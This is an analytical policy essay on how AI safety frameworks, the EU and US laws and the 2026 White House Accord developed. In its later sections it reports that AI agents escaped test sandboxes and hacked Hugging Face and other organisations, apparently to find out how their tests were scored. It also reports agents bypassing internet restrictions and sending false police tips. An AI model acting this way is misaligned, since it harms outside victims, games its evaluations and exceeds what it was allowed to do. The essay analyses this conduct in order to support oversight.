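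The same revision made some of Google's thresholds less precise. An earlier version gave AI progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the new one refers only to "historical rates". But the revision also extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that work against human control. xAI's February 2025 draft included a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.

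Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker passages in Google's and xAI's frameworks. This is a problem in itself, because the Seoul commitments allow companies to change their approach only if they publish their reasons.

A promise that depends on what rivals do isn't necessarily bad. The winning teams in the middle range of Han and colleagues' simulated race made such promises, but they also punished partners who cheated. A company that merely lowers its own safeguards when a rival does harms the public without punishing the rival.

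### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the firmest version of the promise. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed this unconditional pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on what every frontier developer does, so if Anthropic paused alone, it would fall behind while less careful companies kept building, and the total risk might hardly change. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

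Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a less obvious reason. The old rules created enormous pressure to conclude that a model lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force a ruinous pause. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure, but a rule can make a company less safe if it gives testers a strong reason not to find dangerous abilities.

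Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies much more on disclosure in place of the pledge. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of planned safety work, and rules for outside review of regular risk reports, which Anthropic expected to publish every three to six months. An appendix sets out commitments that depend on competitors, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over them. The policy had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

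Critics accept that the pressure was real but draw a different conclusion from it. Gallagher argues that the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and that independent bodies should write and check standards for everyone. She also quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the weakening of pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as a "moving goalpost".

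Karnofsky's argument has a similar weakness. If commercial pressure distorts a company's tests, the company could remove the consequences of a bad result or let someone else run the tests. Version 3.0 partly does both by dropping the automatic pause and providing for outside review. The outside review is an improvement, but a reviewer who finds a serious danger can no longer cite a promise by the company to stop.

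The collective action argument is stronger, but it also reflects poorly on the Seoul commitments. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. If Anthropic had expected them to keep that promise, it would have had much less reason to fear pausing alone. The decision suggests that Anthropic, which was well placed to judge its rivals, did not expect the commitments to restrain them.

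It is unclear whether version 3.0 breaks the Seoul commitments. Anthropic is still a signatory, and a policy that leaves room to continue without adequate safeguards conflicts with the plain meaning of the fourth promise. But the clause that lets companies change their approach covers all eight promises, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. On that reading, Anthropic retreated the furthest but followed the rules for changing its approach better than Google or xAI did.

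By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. No company offered to go first, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that these statements applied only if several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

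A weaker regulatory threat might also explain the retreat, since the forestalling model predicts less voluntary effort when companies have less to fear from government. President Trump's return to office makes this explanation plausible for the United States. But during the same period California began requiring large developers to publish their frameworks, and the EU imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, so the threat hadn't disappeared everywhere. Competition fits the evidence better, because the revised clauses refer to competitors and Anthropic gave competition as its reason. Still, politics may have contributed more than the public explanations suggest, since blaming competitors is more comfortable for a company than admitting that it no longer fears regulators.

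## What changes when a safety measure becomes a legal duty

Under the Seoul commitments, a company that weakens its safety framework is expected to explain the change publicly, but it risks little except criticism. The EU and California have since turned several of these promises into legal duties, with deadlines, fines and officials who can demand documents. But many of the companies covered by these laws were already testing their models and publishing frameworks, so it isn't obvious how much the laws added.

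### The EU's duties for the most capable models

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also have safety duties. This is a risk of widespread harm, for example to public health or security, from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models.

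The AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of these models four duties:

- Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and document the tests.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks.

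Companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had already made promises similar to most of these duties. The main addition is the requirement to report incidents to a regulator.

Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" can be interpreted in many ways. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles that use such terms, because they think regulators are better at judging whether a company's practice is good enough than at writing detailed rules. Their advice depends on regulators and outsiders closely overseeing companies. Without that oversight, a broad principle constrains a company little more than a voluntary commitment does.

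### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in much of the missing detail. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), independent experts prepared it, and its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with Article 55. Otherwise, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

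Under the safety and security chapter, a company first writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. It analyses each risk, decides whether the risk is acceptable by criteria it set in advance, and adds safeguards if it is not. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, monitors the model afterwards, and reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

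These steps closely resemble the Seoul commitments. The main difference is that a company must explain its decisions to an official who can ask further questions. The public may see less, because Article 55 applies confidentiality rules to the information the Commission obtains, including trade secrets.

The Code also calls for companies to use external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a company can't find a qualified one. Article 55 doesn't mention external evaluators. Yet Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that using them was an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A voluntary code can evidently shape what a regulator expects of all companies, including those that didn't sign it.

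The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. This suggests that xAI expected the safety chapter to be less of a burden than the rest. That is plausible, because the chapter mostly commits signatories to processes that xAI had already promised at Seoul, while copyright rules could restrict its training data.

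Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The objection has some basis, as the outside testers example shows. But Meta still has to comply with Article 55, and releasing a model's weights openly wouldn't exempt it, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

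### Enforcement in the EU by December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission couldn't fine a company that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

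The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes supervision before then as very cooperative. The requests signalled that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55.

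Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the EU's AI Office. Some of these companies may have offered only older models, which had more time to comply. But with so many companies involved, a legal duty alone doesn't seem to get every company to publish even a document much less demanding than a safety framework.

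In the most serious case, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November the AI Office asked the companies how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, and how they had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

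The Commission had not formally opened proceedings by early December, although several news outlets called this an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected proceedings to open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates those replies to 24 November and says the Commission had imposed no penalty.

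A case against the companies might fail because it is unclear whether the Act covers models still in testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether it does. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, but the Commission can point to Article 55, which covers risks that come from a model's development.

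In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official offered a compromise in which the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. This is sensible as policy, because the damage from a break-in doesn't depend on whether the model is on sale. It is less clear that the Act provides for this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

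The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell, urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computation and test results. They also wanted the Commission to use all its powers if necessary, up to removing models from the market.

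### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have created a state board to oversee frontier developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires developers to publish information, and it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

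A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

1. use of national standards, international standards and best practices
2. thresholds for dangerous capabilities
3. safeguards
4. review of risks before release or extensive internal use
5. use of outside assessors
6. updates to the framework
7. security of unreleased model weights
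8. response to serious incidents
9. internal governance
10. risks from the company's own use of its models

These subjects concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing certain things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

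A developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it releases the model. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months. The law protects employees who work on serious risks if they report dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so.

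The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. California doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be, so a company could comply with a weak framework as long as it covers every required subject and the company follows it.

The committee's analysis also lists the changes legislators made to answer opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, made the assessments of internal use confidential, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They narrowed some incident categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

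Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that substantially raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU defines incidents more broadly, but its rules may not cover models still in testing, whereas California's clearly cover the internal use of unreleased models.

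New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers less time to report an incident. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
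|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations, plus designated models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No revenue threshold | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Start | Duties on 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
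| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties differ enormously for a large company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic brought in $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes. At that rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be nearly $1 billion. A company that follows SB 53 is therefore probably more worried about bad publicity, or about giving plaintiffs evidence for other lawsuits, than about the fine.

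Legislators have also returned to independent checks, which SB 53 left out. Illinois's SB 315 deals with independent audits of developers. In California, an early version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices, and that certified companies get some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with the state and follow standards of conduct. Rules on auditors' quality and independence matter because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

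### Anthropic's framework before and after the laws

Anthropic offers the clearest comparison because it wrote a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the framework less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect.

| Subject | Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025 | Compliance framework and legal duties from 2026 |
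|---|---|---|
| Risks | Thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research; cyberattacks only under study | The same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, and sabotage or loss of control by AI |
| Reports to government | Notice to the US government if a model needed stronger protections | Incident reports and regular summaries of internal risks to California; incident reports to the EU's AI Office |
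| Staff concerns | Anonymous internal channel | Anonymous channel with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to officers and directors |
| Changes to the document | Published by the company | Published with a justification within 30 days |
| Penalty for breaking it | None in law | Up to $1 million per violation in California |

The new framework covered cyberattacks and loss of control more formally. The law probably contributed, since SB 53 includes both in its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's Code lists them among its four main risks. But Anthropic's models were also becoming much better at hacking, so the company would have had reason to add cyberattacks anyway. Anthropic said that much of the framework came from practices it had followed for years.

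The law had a larger role in creating the new reporting channels. A company might study the risks of its internal use without being told to, but it wouldn't choose to send summaries to California's emergency-services office. The law's default reporting interval of three months is also close to the three to six months that Anthropic later set for its public risk reports. This is only weak evidence that the law influenced those reports, because quarterly reporting is common in business. But the influence is plausible, since a company that had to do the analysis for California could publish a version with little extra work.

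Safety duties imposed in one place mostly have effects everywhere. Anyone can read a framework published for California, and a company that makes a model safer to satisfy the EU usually makes the same model safer for everyone. Reports to officials, however, go only to the jurisdiction that requires them. OpenAI's default text watermark is the clearest example of a measure that users get only in the EU, but it comes from the EU AI Act's rule on content marking, not from its safety duties.

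### An alleged breach of SB 53

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards that critics believed its framework required. The Midas Project alleged that this broke the law. OpenAI said that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it was confident it had complied.

Before 2026, this would have been a dispute about whether a company had kept a promise. SB 53 made it a legal question, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty. The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to its ban on false or misleading statements. OpenAI could therefore have broken its framework even if it had honestly misread it. But a court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and only California's attorney general can bring the case.

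If SB 53 had been in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have found it harder to defend publishing the system card late, because the law requires a report no later than the release. Google had called the release experimental, and SB 53 does exempt access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. But that exemption would be hard to apply to a model that the general public could use for ordinary tasks.

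It is less clear whether SB 53 would require a new report for Google's improved Deep Think mode. The law requires one when a model is substantially modified, but each company sets its own criteria for what counts as substantial in its framework. Google must have such criteria and follow them, but it keeps a lot of control over how often it must report.

These cases show how legal enforcement could discourage ambitious promises. If a company can be penalized for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework modest and vague. Separating the compliance framework from the voluntary policy, as Anthropic does, would be one way to limit that risk, though a company subject to several laws might also separate them to have one document for regulators. The voluntary policy could still have legal consequences, because SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a company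 manages catastrophic risk. These could include a claim to follow a policy that the company was secretly ignoring.

### Whether the laws changed what companies do

There is a strong case that the laws merely codified existing practice for the largest developers. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice, but that some reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which are among the companies most likely to meet both of SB 53's thresholds, had all published a framework before Newsom signed the bill, so none of them needed it to make them publish their first.

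Writing a safety measure into law can still matter if it stops companies from dropping what they started voluntarily. SB 53 prevents a large developer from simply taking its framework down, but it protects the framework's content much less. Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Even if the pledge had been in its compliance framework, the company could have removed it by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days, which is close to what the Seoul commitments already called for.

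The first year of enforcement also offers little evidence that the laws kept developers from abandoning their safety frameworks, because no leading developer was clearly about to do so in 2025. This was true even though US federal pressure on companies had weakened and several companies had loosened their promises. A legal minimum may bring a benefit only later, if a company under financial strain wants to stop testing or publishing, but that benefit could be large.

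xAI is the best candidate for a laggard that a law reached. After its placeholder draft, it missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished framework. It signed the Code's safety chapter at the end of July, and published the fuller version in August, the month the EU duties began. This timing fits legal pressure well. But xAI was also facing public criticism for releasing Grok 4 in July without a system card, and Gallagher's account of Grok Code Fast 1 suggests that the finished framework did little to restrain its next release.

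Elsewhere, there is little evidence about laggards. Most of the companies that had no framework are too small, or train models that are too small, to meet SB 53's thresholds. EU rules cover more of them, and Arab48 reports that the August 2026 requests went to Chinese companies too. If Mistral gave the AI Office a framework, as the Code requires for any model with systemic risk, only officials can judge whether it is good.

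The laws most clearly added something in incident reporting. Virkkunen's account shows that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office reports that the Act required, and that the office could follow up when those reports left gaps. The companies had also disclosed some incidents publicly, so the law didn't produce all of this openness. But a regulator can ask about incidents that a company chose to leave out of its public statements.

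California's system may have had a similar effect, but the public can't check yet. The state keeps individual incident reports confidential, and its emergency-services office doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

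## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the White House accord

In 2026, AI agents escaped from their developers' tests and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Over the next few months, the developers paused training, held back a new model and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. US politicians opened investigations during the same period, and on 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("the Accord"). The order of these events helps to show which measures companies took because of political pressure and which they took because of the break-ins.

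### The break-ins and their disclosure

Developers test whether an agent can hack by giving it practice targets in an environment that is supposed to be isolated. In the 2026 incidents, this isolation failed and agents accessed real systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents.

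The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how their test was scored.

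Anthropic disclosed its first three cases on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Some of the tests dated back to April, so OpenAI's trouble may have prompted Anthropic to search its records or to publish what it had already found. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing, because the victim had already gone public. The EU's AI Act may also have required both companies to report the incidents.

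The incidents continued in October. Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

### Company measures and political events in order

The table lists the companies' measures alongside political events from the same months. Most of the dates for OpenAI's August measures come from its *Path to Astra* (2026), named after its GPT-6 Astra model. Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

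| Date in 2026 | Company measures | Political events |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | | Trump's executive order on voluntary review of models before release |
| Summer | | Start of the FTC's investigation, not yet public |
| 2 August | | Start of the EU's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 7 August | OpenAI's pause of internal Astra work that did not meet stricter controls | |
| 18 August | OpenAI's announcement of a two-week pause in some training before release, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | |
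| 31 August | Anthropic's announcement that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks | |
| 5–11 September | | Senator Josh Hawley's investigation of OpenAI |
| 12 September | Anthropic's promise of embedded external evaluators, which OpenAI said it would match | |
| 14 September | | Press report of a draft AI bill in the Senate |
| By 25 September | OpenAI's wider pause for its most capable models | |
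| 28 September | Press report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | Signing of the Accord | Signing of the Accord |
| 30 September | | FTC official's confirmation of the investigation |
| Mid-October | | FTC demands for documents, and a lawsuit against OpenAI by eight states |

The August pauses came before Hawley's investigation and about two months before the FTC demanded documents, so neither can have caused them. The FTC's earlier, quiet work is harder to rule out as a cause. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the FTC's investigation to the summer, and Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If FTC staff contacted the companies in July or August, the pauses may have been a response to an inquiry that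 wasn't yet public.

OpenAI's first pause also came five days after the EU gained the power to impose fines. This is probably a coincidence, because companies had known that date for two years and OpenAI had a much more immediate reason to act, having traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents 18 days earlier.

The September pause came even sooner after an incident. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. Within five days OpenAI had announced a pause in all other training, testing and operation involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to a different escape, by agents that had probed US government sites over the summer.

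The order of events therefore suggests that the break-ins were the main cause of the pauses. A hearing or subpoena that came after a pause can't have caused it, but the expectation of one could have, because a company whose agents attack strangers can expect political trouble. The victims might sue as well, and in September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

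Companies also had commercial reasons to pause. Businesses won't give an agent access to their accounts or customer records if it ignores the limits they set. Training that rewards an agent for cheating on a test may make it less useful for real work.

Conviction alone seems to have been too weak to prevent the incidents at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, some staff were worried enough to speak up, but the company took costly measures only after the danger became public.

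OpenAI gave up revenue when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Customers also care about whether a model stays within scope, so this case is less clear than that of OpenAI's text watermark, which many users did not want. The Senate investigation was already public, so political pressure may have made OpenAI more cautious, but the test results alone could explain the decision.

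Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embed outside evaluators in the company, where they could observe tests and safeguards in real time. The essay also called for coordination within the industry and between governments. Ordinary customers had little reason to ask for embedded evaluators, and companies had made the least progress on the 2023 promises that exposed them to outside scrutiny.

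Amodei made the promise within a week of Hawley opening his investigation. But he had probably been working on the essay for longer than that, and it addresses a much wider political question than one company's break-in. He could have been motivated by conviction, a wish to shape future rules and concern about the political reaction. OpenAI's promise is easier to explain, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, made it in response to Amodei's. A public promise by one company can put pressure on its closest rival to act, even if no government asks it to.

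The lawsuit by the eight states belongs mostly with the earlier disputes over chatbots and teenagers, so it provides little evidence about the response to the break-ins. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* includes a headline describing the case as about young people's safety and mental health on ChatGPT.

### The Accord

President Trump published the Accord on his social network, Truth Social. Its full title is *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it.

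The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
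- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord has no deadlines and no penalty for breaking it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also has no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

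The four layers resemble the internal controls, internal auditors, outside audit firm and board audit committee that check a listed company's accounts. Stelling and colleagues had found that AI companies' safety frameworks were weakest in this area, compared with the best existing practice. But financial auditors are regulated and check accounts against common rules, and investors can read their opinions. Under the Accord, the reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires a company to show them to the government or the public.

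The clause about hacking is a clear sign that the break-ins influenced the text. The 2023 White House commitments covered models that might help a person carry out a cyberattack and models that might copy themselves. The Accord adds the possibility that a company's own model will attack someone by mistake during training. Three of the six signatories had already experienced this in some form during their tests.

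### Whether the Accord replaced a law

The Biden administration had presented its commitments as a step towards regulation, but the Trump White House did not present the Accord that way. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. The text allows that lawmakers may one day turn the measures into law, but the companies said they were committed to them regardless.

The signatories and officials disagreed about how much remained to be done. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. In Basu's account, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled because the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

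Congress had stronger proposals. The Great American AI Act dates from June, and House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Stan reported that the Senate draft with a duty of care would also let the federal government block unsafe models. On the day the companies signed the Accord, Senate opponents blocked a bill for federal review of models before release.

In the forestalling model's terms, the near-term chance of a strict federal law was low because the president opposed one and the Senate had just failed to advance one. This fits Lyon's account of governments that settle for voluntary agreements when they can't or won't impose anything stronger. The companies gave up little by signing, and they gained the president's public approval during an embarrassing month.

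The threat of regulation was greater in the longer term. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited by CBS News, 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Companies that expected a different Congress or president to act on those opinions had a reason to show that they could police themselves. Both explanations may be right, since a promise that requires little of a company now can still help it argue against regulation later.

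The White House had begun to move towards some oversight with its June executive order, before the Hugging Face attack in July. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a framework under which developers of certain frontier models could submit them for review before release. Unlike the reporting rule in Biden's order, the framework was voluntary. The attack probably made a second announcement more attractive.

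### What each layer added

Five of the six signatories had already signed the 2023 commitments, and the sixth, xAI, had promised much the same in Seoul. Each of the six had also published a safety framework. Most of what the Accord added was therefore provisions for checking the companies' work.

| Layer | Closest promise in 2023 | Practice before the Accord | Likely addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Safety frameworks at all six companies | Small, except for the attention to unintended hacking during training |
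| Internal checking team | Giving trust and safety teams real power | Some form of accountability in all six frameworks | Uncertain, because the Accord doesn't say how large or independent the team must be |
| External auditor | Outside red-teaming, but no audit of the company | US government testing at four or more of the companies, and embedded evaluators promised by two | Moderate, especially at companies with little outside checking |
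| Board committee | None | A safety committee of OpenAI's board since 2024 | Potentially large at companies without a similar committee |

Outside testing had spread before the Accord. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the US government's testing body since 2024, and the newsletter Superintelligence reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later signed agreements for pre-release testing. These tests mainly examine the model, while an auditor under the Accord would examine the company's controls, including those it uses during training, when several of the break-ins became possible. A model could pass a government test in a secure laboratory and still escape from a badly configured test at the company that made it.

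The value of the board committee depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's founders will hold a majority of the votes on most matters, and Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. A committee can still demand information and make it harder for executives to claim nobody warned them. But it will struggle to stop a release if the people who can replace the directors want it.

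The Accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments in other respects. Its four layers don't include public reports on new models, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, or marks on AI-generated content. The companies' earlier promises and several laws still cover these measures, so the omission doesn't permit companies to stop them. But a company could satisfy the Accord without telling the public more about its models than it already does.

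Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, but neither company signed the Accord. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and have safety frameworks, which makes them a useful comparison group. If they hire auditors and set up board committees at about the same time as the signatories, the Accord probably wasn't the main cause. If only the signatories take these steps, the case that the Accord made a difference will be stronger, although Microsoft and Amazon may have declined to sign because they found the promises harder to keep.

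### The deadlines set in December

The Accord had no timetable until the White House set up a task force to follow up on it. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's council of science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

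On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. CNA carried the dates from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
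| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The news site Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That is fair, because anyone can check whether a company has announced an auditor by the deadline. But there is no penalty for missing a deadline, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board review on time.

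The order of the deadlines is a little strange, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they must settle the minimum standards for the controls it will assess. This could work well if the auditor helps identify gaps in the standards, or badly if a company chooses an auditor it likes and then writes rules it can easily pass. Each company also sets its own standards, so the six companies could end up with different definitions of an adequate control.

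Politics best explains these dates. The task force has 120 days, which end around 12 February 2027 if the period began with the charter. All the deadlines fall before then, so officials will have something to report. The November elections may also have made the companies more eager to show progress, since a Congress controlled by the party opposing the president was about to take office.

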